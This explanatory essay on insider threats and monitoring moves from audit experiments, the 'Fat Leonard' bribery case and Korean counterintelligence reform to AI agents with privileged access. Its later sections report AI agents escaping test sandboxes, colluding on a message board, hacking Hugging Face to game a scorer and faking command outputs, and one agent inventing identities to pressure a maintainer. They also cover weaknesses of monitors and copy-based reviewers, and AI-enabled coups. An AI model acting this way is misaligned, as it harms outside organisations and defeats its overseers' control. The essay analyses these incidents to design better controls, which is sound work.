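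A captured monitor can pass almost any number of random tests. Suppose a security manager faces two planted violations a year. If he ignores one violation in ten at random, the tests have a 65% chance of catching him within five years. But if he ignores only his friends' violations, and strangers commit all the planted ones, he will pass every time and gain a reputation for honesty. A useful test has to involve someone he would want to protect, which means persuading a member of his circle to cooperate, and that person might warn him instead.

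Planted violations cause further problems at high-security sites. A fake theft of nuclear material could prompt an armed response, and staff who have seen several tests may assume that a real theft is another test. A real thief could also claim to be carrying out a test, much as Edwin Wilson claimed to be working for the CIA. An office outside the site should therefore log each test before it begins, so that investigators can check such a claim.

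### Auditors in Gujarat

Changing who chooses and pays the monitor may make bribery less tempting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. They also sent other engineers to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

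Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had missed or hidden nearly nine violations in ten. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, which suggests that their managers expected honest reports to have consequences.

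The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. In a separate part of the project, increasing the number of inspections alone had less effect. Retired staff of the pollution regulator carried out the extra inspections, raising the number from about two to four a year per plant, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same research team, found that the extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. The regulator's staff had already been choosing the worst plants to inspect, and the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators.

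### Road builders in Indonesia

The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on corruption in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build small roads with government money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Olken had some villages told, after receiving the money but before starting construction, that they were certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

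Olken measured theft without relying on the auditors. He sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the materials and labour should have cost. Villages with the normal chance of an audit could not account for about 28% of what they claimed to have spent on the roads. In villages that expected an audit for certain, the figure was about 19%, so the certainty of an audit reduced the missing money by only roughly a third.

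Some of the corruption also changed form, as officials who expected an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives. An auditor checking receipts would find this harder to challenge. Other researchers also warn that people adapt to predictable checks. According to a Cato Institute research brief (2022), economic theory favours random audits over predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. Audits that were certain to happen probably worked in Olken's villages because nobody can easily hide how much gravel is in a road.

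### What carries over to secret organisations

These two experiments are the best evidence in this area because they used random assignment and measured the misconduct independently. Neither involved weapons, state secrets or people protecting a hidden group within a security service. Still, some of the changes would be easy to copy. Government auditors are seldom paid directly by the unit they inspect, but its commander may write their evaluations or influence their next posting, which gives the commander similar power over them. Someone outside the unit should write those evaluations and decide the postings.

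Random assignment is harder when few auditors have the right clearance. Suppose a programme has six cleared auditors, one of them captured. If each unit keeps the same auditor, the captured one can protect his friends for as long as he stays. If a computer assigns auditors at random each year, the chance that he will audit a particular unit three years running is only 0.5%. He still has a 42% chance of auditing it at least once in that time, so random assignment, like rotating partners, gives less protection against a single theft than against a scheme that needs his help every year.

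Repeat measurements carry over well to things that a second person can count or weigh, such as nuclear material or rifles. They are much less useful for judging whether a spy's unexplained cash went to an informant, because the informant may be unreachable or lie. Every repeat check also gives another person access to secret information. A secret organisation can't publish the findings, so it loses the public pressure that may have contributed to Olken's result. A report to a cleared committee outside the organisation could supply some of that pressure if the committee can punish people.

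### "Fat Leonard" and the naval investigator

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman known as "Fat Leonard", ran Glenn Defense Marine Asia, which supplied American warships in Asian ports. He later pleaded guilty to defrauding the US Navy of $35 million. From 2006 the Naval Criminal Investigative Service opened 27 investigations into his company and closed them all without acting against it, according to The Washington Post's *Navy repeatedly dismissed evidence ‘Fat Leonard’ was cheating fleet*.

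The early failures did not require a corrupt investigator. NCIS had moved most of its fraud specialists to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001, cutting their number from 140 to eight by 2002, and until 2008 it had none in Asia. In 2006 an agent took five days to confirm that the company had submitted a false bill for pumping sewage, then closed the case and noted that he would refer it to the ship's commanding officer. That officer, who had accepted expensive dinners from Francis, says nobody told him about the dispute.

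NCIS agents also relied on compromised experts. In 2007 they asked the Navy's contracting office in Singapore about an anonymous letter accusing the company of overcharging. The office replied that the allegations were false. Court records later showed that Francis had been paying two contracting officials there. One of them, the supervisor Paul Simpkins, took $350,000 in bribes.

That was about 1% of the fraud Francis admitted. By Tirole's formula, if concealment was worth $35 million to Francis and *k* was 0.6, the Navy would have had to offer $21 million for an honest report. A much smaller reward would have exceeded what Francis paid, but he could have raised his offer.

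Francis's most valuable source was John Beliveau, a supervisory agent at NCIS. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *NCIS Agent Pleads Guilty in International Navy Bribery Scandal* (2013), Francis began entertaining him in 2008 with dinners, nightclubs and prostitutes, and Beliveau's crimes began in January 2011. Beliveau regularly searched NCIS databases for reports on the company and gave Francis copies. The reports identified cooperating witnesses, the email accounts that investigators had obtained and the steps they planned next. Beliveau also advised Francis on how to stall the inquiries.

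Beliveau continued after he moved from Singapore to Virginia in April 2012. If someone outside his office had reviewed who was reading the case files, they might have asked why he still needed them. An investigator recruited by a network can also blackmail it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* (2016) quotes an email in which Beliveau complained to Francis about his pay and warned, "I can be your best friend or your worst enemy."

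NCIS realised in 2012 that one of its agents was leaking. It assigned a few people to a new investigation and recruited about six supply officers and fleet staff, who signed agreements not to discuss it with anyone else in the Navy. In the summer of 2013 investigators put false entries in the case files saying that several inquiries were closing for lack of evidence. Francis soon texted the "good news" to an employee. Navy officials also lured him with the prospect of a large contract extension, according to Service to America Medals' *James McWhirter, Mark W. Pletcher and the Navy Bribery Scandal Team*. That September Francis flew to San Diego to meet two admirals. The authorities arrested him there and arrested Beliveau in Virginia the same day.

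The false entries resemble Rahman's planted violations, since investigators knew what they had planted and could see who acted on it. But they planted the entries after they had identified the leak. Using false entries routinely could mislead honest investigators and give defence lawyers a reason to question every other entry in the files. The investigators were also lucky that the Justice Department had sent Google a warrant for Francis's emails only a few days before he tried to delete them.

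A simpler measure had worked earlier. Supply officers suspected that Francis's company exaggerated how much sewage it pumped, so they had ships fit flow meters. They estimated that this and other changes saved the Navy $30 million over three years. Throughout, they were sharing their discussions with Commander Jose Luis Sanchez, who was taking bribes from Francis. Sanchez could warn Francis about the meters, but that did not change the readings.

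A judge sentenced Beliveau to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $20 million. Francis fled house arrest in 2022, and Venezuelan authorities caught him 17 days later. He received a 15-year sentence in November 2024 and lost an appeal in December 2025, according to Omni's *Bedragaren ”Fat Leonard” vill bli benådad av Trump*. Downey (2026) reports in *‘Fat Leonard’ Corrupted The Navy. Will Trump Pardon Him?* that Francis intends to ask President Trump for a pardon.

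### South Korea's military counterintelligence

Bribery mattered much less in South Korea. Hanahoe, roughly "group of one", was a private club of army officers led by Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, who had been classmates at the military academy. Members helped one another to promotions and important commands. In 1973 military investigators looked into the club during a scandal involving another general, but President Park Chung-hee protected Chun. In 1979 Park put Chun in charge of the Defense Security Command, which was responsible for watching the army for disloyalty.

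When the head of the national intelligence agency killed Park in October 1979, Chun's command led the investigation. On 12 December Chun used that position to have the army's chief of staff arrested without the acting president's prior approval, while other Hanahoe members brought troops into Seoul. Chun became president the following year. President Kim Young-sam removed the club's members from senior posts in 1993.

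The command continued after the club ended, and changed its name and structure several times, including in 2018 after the discovery of a plan for martial law. It later became the Defense Counterintelligence Command. But a single chain of command continued to gather intelligence, monitor military personnel and investigate crimes, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea's military counterintelligence command reform takes shape, concerns remain*.

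On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which lasted a few hours. Investigators and prosecutors allege that the counterintelligence command sent personnel to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and prepared to detain political figures. Its commander, Yeo In-hyung, had attended the same high school as Yoon and the defence minister, which led critics to compare them with Hanahoe. A shared school is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the command could have been following orders from its lawful superiors. In January 2026 Yeo was on trial over the deployments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command involved in martial law bid* (2026).

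That month an advisory committee recommended breaking up the command, and the ministry announced its plan in June. The command closed on 30 July 2026 and its successors began work on 3 August, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s military counter-intelligence command reform takes shape but concerns remain*. The Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters detects threats but can't run criminal cases. The Defense Security Support Group inspects how units protect secrets and works out how breaches happened. A new unit in the existing Criminal Investigation Command searches premises and pursues suspects, and it has inherited the old command's investigative authority under martial law. The government also abolished the monitoring of service members' activities and the collection of unofficial opinions about officers.

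### Whether to divide a monitor's powers

Supporters of the Korean reform argue that no single military organisation should control intelligence gathering, inspections and criminal investigations. An officer who can watch his rivals, choose which accusations to pursue and arrest people has most of what he needs to take power. Chun had all three powers, and removing any one of them would have made his 1979 coup harder, though Hanahoe also had troops.

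Critics of the reform fear gaps between the new bodies, like those between honest offices before the Fort Hood shooting. A leak of military technology, which one body used to handle alone, could now involve all three bodies. Passing intelligence to investigators too early could alert a suspect, and waiting too long could give him time to destroy evidence. The ministry has a council through which the three share information, according to Herald Business' *Defense Counterintelligence Command dissolved after 49 years as two successor bodies launch*.

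Dividing powers between bodies can also make it easier to block a case. Suppose that each body independently has a 5% chance of being captured. If one body holds all the powers, there is a 5% chance that captured officials control them all and can block a case. If the powers are split between three bodies, the chance that all three are captured is about 0.01%. But if a case must pass through each body in turn, capturing any one of them is enough to block it, and the chance of that is about 14%.

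The three Korean bodies are not fully independent, because all answer to the defence minister. An anonymous ministry official told The Korea Herald that the reform might "disperse functions without fully dispersing control". The table adds a 5% chance that the minister is captured and can direct all three. It also shows the effect of an outside inspector who can reopen any case and has the same 5% chance of being captured.

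| Arrangement | All powers in captured hands | Someone can block a case |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent bodies | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three bodies under one minister | 5% | 19% |
| The same, with an outside inspector | 5% | 1% |

The percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that dividing powers under one minister does little against a disloyal minister and makes cover-ups easier. Dividing powers still offers some protection, because a minister who wants to misuse three bodies has to give orders to three commanders, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. That protection is weaker if the commanders are old friends, or if the same staff move to new offices. The first head of the new counterintelligence headquarters had been the old command's acting commander, though he also oversaw that command's dissolution.

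An outside inspector greatly reduces the danger of cover-ups. The Francis investigation had some of this protection because NCIS worked alongside the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which belongs to the Pentagon's inspector general rather than the Navy. To limit a minister's misuse of all three bodies, the inspector would also need to see the minister's orders to them and be able to report directly to the legislature. The inspector would be an attractive target for capture too, so someone else should choose which cases to recheck.

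## Automated operators with privileged access

Some insiders are now automated operators, meaning AI agents or other software that use privileged access to act without a person approving each step. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a command line. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that agents can also collude without being told to. In both, the agents were taking hacking tests with some safety filters switched off, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often agents would collude in ordinary use. They are more useful for checking which controls designed for people still work on agents.

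### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each was meant to work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from other agents.

About 1,200 agents found one another anyway and set up a message board on a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. From 8 to 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which studies the risks of AI agents, carried out the investigation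 with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained that way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

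METR inferred these aims from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The same text shows that the board formed as agents posted requests for help to anyone who might read them, whereas a human recruiting for a private network has to find out whom to trust. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

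One agent later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents and appointed recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Agents that had seen their flag improperly called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them. Recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing left to lose. Shared guilt ties human members to a group in much the same way.

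Very few agents refused. Of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that it would continue because the task was impossible and "peers" were "doing it". METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

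### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had isolated the sandboxes, restricted their network access and installed security monitoring. People and systems had detected parts of the problem long before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response |
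| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service, removed a shared login from new work and resumed testing on 7 July |
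| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Traced it to agents, stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The warnings did not reach the people who needed them, much as happened before the Fort Hood shooting. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of its existence or its significance. They therefore treated the crash as a security flaw to repair. The repair deleted the old messages, and agents started a new board the day after testing resumed.

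OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly by luck. While investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own response to the break-in, a detail Willison (2026) picked out as his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew the agents were responsible.

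### The British test runs

Eight days after OpenAI made the connection, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in its own research. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

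Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages do not support a reliable comparison of the models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent.

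In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

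AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve them only by going outside the rules. But the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed, so the misconfiguration only partly explains its behaviour.

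### Separate identities and narrow permissions

A shared login hides which agent acted, just as it does with human administrators. Before July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same login for the software service, so the service's records could show that an agent had done something, but the login alone could not identify which one. METR had to match messages on the board with the agents' own transcripts to find out which agents had written them.

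Official guidance on this problem is still at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST published a non-binding concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One of its questions is how an organisation can give an agent minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which was published a month earlier and is also non-binding, recommends giving agents their own identities and keeping people accountable for them.

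Each run needs its own identity, since thousands of copies of one model may be working at once. The identity should name the person who launched the run and expire when the run ends. The organisation itself has to issue the identity, because an agent that can create accounts can invent colleagues, as the one in the AISI test did.

After one agent on the message board accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so even a sound identity scheme depends on recipients checking signatures.

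Narrow permissions are useful for agents too, but a list of permissions can understate what an agent is able to do. The agents on the board needed only the access that let them install software. Nobody had designed the service to keep its users apart, so the same access also let them leave messages. An organisation therefore has to know what a permission is for and test what an agent can do with it. OpenAI now requires risky code to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one flaw in a shared service should no longer be enough to get through. AISI will require its researchers to justify internet access for each test.

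Tight permissions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The first message on OpenAI's earlier board, in May, came from an agent that needed a file it could not reach. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Agents should therefore have an acceptable way to fail when they cannot complete a task with their permissions, such as reporting that it is impossible. This should earn them as much credit as a genuine solution. Agents might then give up too easily on hard but possible tasks, so somebody would have to check a sample of these reports.

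### Approval by more than one party

Approval by a second party worked in the AISI case. The malicious code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, and the maintainer reviewed it properly. The invented identities were meant to make one operator look like several people, which would defeat any rule that counts approvals without checking who gave them.

People can't approve everything that agents do. The OpenAI board averaged about 14,000 messages a day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 29 people working eight-hour days, and the agents' commands would need checking as well. Human approval is more realistic for a small number of important actions, such as giving an agent a new permission, launching a very large group of agents or changing how the organisation records their work.

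The agents also had an approval system, which failed in a way familiar to human organisations. They announced risky steps on the board and went ahead if nobody objected. A control that treats silence as consent will let through anything that reviewers are too slow to read. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes proposal, received none and proceeded.

### Recording, pooling and fresh starts

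Of all the controls, recording improves the most when the insider is software. Human conspirators can avoid it by talking in person, whereas OpenAI could give METR about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning. Recording an agent also doesn't invade anyone's privacy, except where the transcript includes what a person typed.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results, in which an agent made a command appear to produce output it had not. All the fakes that METR noticed were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to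 different runs or different logs. The main record should come from a system that the agent cannot reach, such as the separate log for human administrators.

METR saw no inclination to fake the chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full record could have read them. It suggested this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, the openness depends partly on how the developer trains the model, and a different training method could remove it.

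Pooling records matters for agents for the same reason it does for people. The internal team's observation in May, the scan in June and the crash in July each looked like a limited technical problem. OpenAI is now centralising its response to such incidents and deciding in advance who may stop a test. It also plans to treat unauthorised contact between agents as a reason to escalate a case.

The rough equivalent of rotation and compulsory leave is to end a run and start a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the old one. This works only if nothing remains for the new copy to find. On 9 July the agent that had started the board sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and more working time, which then became the main coordinator. Ten days later, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator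 access. An employer that replaces an agent also has to clear the places where the agent could have left notes. If the employer trained the model while agents were using a message board, as OpenAI did with the experimental model, the new copy may be inclined to look for one.

### Punishment, leniency and reporting

Leniency works on people because of fears that have no clear equivalent for an agent whose run will end in a few days whatever it does. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own chance of passing the test. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent decided to go ahead. Threatening to shut the agents down would probably not have divided this group.

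Training is the nearest thing to reward and punishment, but it changes later versions of a model and gives the current agent nothing to bargain over. It can also teach the wrong lesson, and OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour seen in July. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Probing of this kind became more common during at least one training run. The commanders at Malmstrom had likewise rewarded perfect scores without asking how officers achieved them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment, meaning the model's aims did not match its developer's, as much as a failure of security.

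Reporting by colleagues exposed nothing here. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no way to do it. One of these wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as a proper authority.

The second reason suggests an easy improvement, which is to give every agent a reporting tool and tell it when to use it. Fear of retaliation would deter agents less than it deters people, although the agents did put pressure on one another. How much the tool would help is uncertain, because agents that saw no route to a human did not look for one. Investigators would need a way to sort the reports, since thousands of agents could send the same false alarm.

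Clear instructions may help more than the threat of punishment. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended flaw, and they worked around the instruction. But when OpenAI later gave agents the fuller instructions and software its customers use, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary tests.

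### Why a copy is not a second approver

Two-person control depends on the chance that the second person will refuse. The random-pairing calculation relied on few people being willing to collude, but copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. If the 533 agents on the board had been paired at random, at least four in five pairs would have consisted of two participants in the attack.

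The agents' behaviour depended on their situation as well as on the model. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the board. Agents usually found it after failing at an impossible task, and then joined readily. An identical copy that had never seen the messages might have rejected the plan. Keeping a reviewer away from the other agents' arguments could therefore make it more independent, although it would still have to read some of what it is reviewing.

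The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used a stolen login to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

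An extra copy of a reviewer may add little. For example, suppose that each reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests. If the reviewers are copies, suppose also that they all miss the same 8% of harmful requests and that their remaining misses are random.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.00% |

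These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real overlap for the models in the July incident. The example shows why an organisation should measure that overlap before relying on a second agent. Models from different developers may share fewer weaknesses, but they are trained on much of the same text, and the same argument can mislead them. For the most dangerous acts, the second approver should be a person, or a simple program that enforces a fixed limit and cannot be persuaded.

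### What developers claim for their monitoring

A second agent can still be a useful monitor, as long as nobody counts it as an independent approval. OpenAI uses models to read other models' chains of thought and look for signs of deception or sabotage. Before July, this monitoring concentrated on agents that wrote code for OpenAI's staff and largely left out research work such as ExploitGym. OpenAI is now extending it and aims to cover every case in which a model is connected to tools.

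OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says that "auto-review", a feature in which a second model checks risky commands for customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. It gives no false-alarm rate for either system. If a monitor had also interrupted hundreds of harmless experiments, staff might have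 started ignoring its alerts before July.

Alerts can also come too late. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An alert within 30 minutes would be fast enough for that attack, but it would not prevent an action that takes an agent seconds, such as deleting a database. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, which should help with fast attacks but will sometimes stop legitimate work.

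### People who direct many agents

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack on Hugging Face, but the same capacity for coordinated work could serve someone who intended misuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need to win those people over.

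They describe two other routes to the same result. The head of an AI project could build secretly loyal systems that would pass security tests and serve him later. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain an unmatched advantage in fields such as hacking, weapons development and strategy.

The first part of the argument also applies to a private network inside an organisation. Suppose a scheme needs 20 people and agents could replace 17 of them. If each person has a 1% chance per year of exposing the scheme, the survival formula gives 20 people a 67% chance of keeping it secret for two years and three people a 94% chance. The three would also have fewer people to recruit.

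It is less certain whether agents would be such willing accomplices. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refused reliably would be harder to corrupt than a frightened junior officer. The July evidence is discouraging because most of the agents followed their peers into an attack they had recognised as out of bounds, even though those peers had no authority over them. However, the agents had been working with reduced safeguards. Someone who controls a model's instructions and training can also remove safeguards, so refusal gives the least protection against the people at the top, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most.

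AI agents can't yet replace every accomplice. Somebody still has to carry a container out of a vault, and soldiers can disobey orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing about future systems more capable than people, whereas the agents on the message board often worked badly together. They acted on false theories about when their systems would restart, overwrote one another's files and spent days trying to trick their way past a check that did not exist. These failings would matter less for data theft or fraud, where nearly all the work happens on a computer.

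An insider who uses agents instead of human accomplices avoids the risk that an accomplice will confess out of guilt, but the agents leave a written record of what they did and usually why. The insider therefore has a strong reason to gain control of those records.

### Checks on the people in charge

The first proposed check is to log how staff, including the most senior, use AI systems inside the organisation. The log should show who instructed an agent and who changed its safeguards. It is of little use if an executive it covers can edit it or dismiss its only reader, so an outside body needs a copy, or at least the fingerprints that reveal changes. Reading the logs is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI over six days on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 for each. Routine monitoring would cost less because it would involve fewer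 repeated searches, but nobody could afford to examine every transcript in that depth.

Joint approval would require a second person to agree before anyone removed a model's safeguards, changed its loyalties or gave a large group of agents access to a critical system. The second person should not owe their job to the first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. One disloyal supplier could then corrupt only part of the system, although each additional supplier adds insiders who could leak or sabotage it.

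Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and records. The METR investigation was a brief version of this, and its findings depended partly on the terms of access. OpenAI first gave the three investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set, which changed some of their conclusions. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment beyond free computing.

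OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period and agreed seven questions with the investigators. This scope excluded the earlier message boards in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the analysis concentrated on one week in July. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted considering whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

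That admission describes a mild version of the pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, who risked losing customers if they reported too much pollution. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, required by law if necessary. METR has asked for less. It wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

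An evaluator already embedded in June could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, whereas investigators who arrive after an incident can only reconstruct it. But permanent access creates new risks, because an evaluator who can read a company's transcripts and question its staff is an insider with privileged access. A rival or a foreign government would have good reason to recruit such an evaluator, and one who has worked beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Evaluators therefore need limited access, a log of their searches and regular rotation. Somebody other than the company should choose and pay them.
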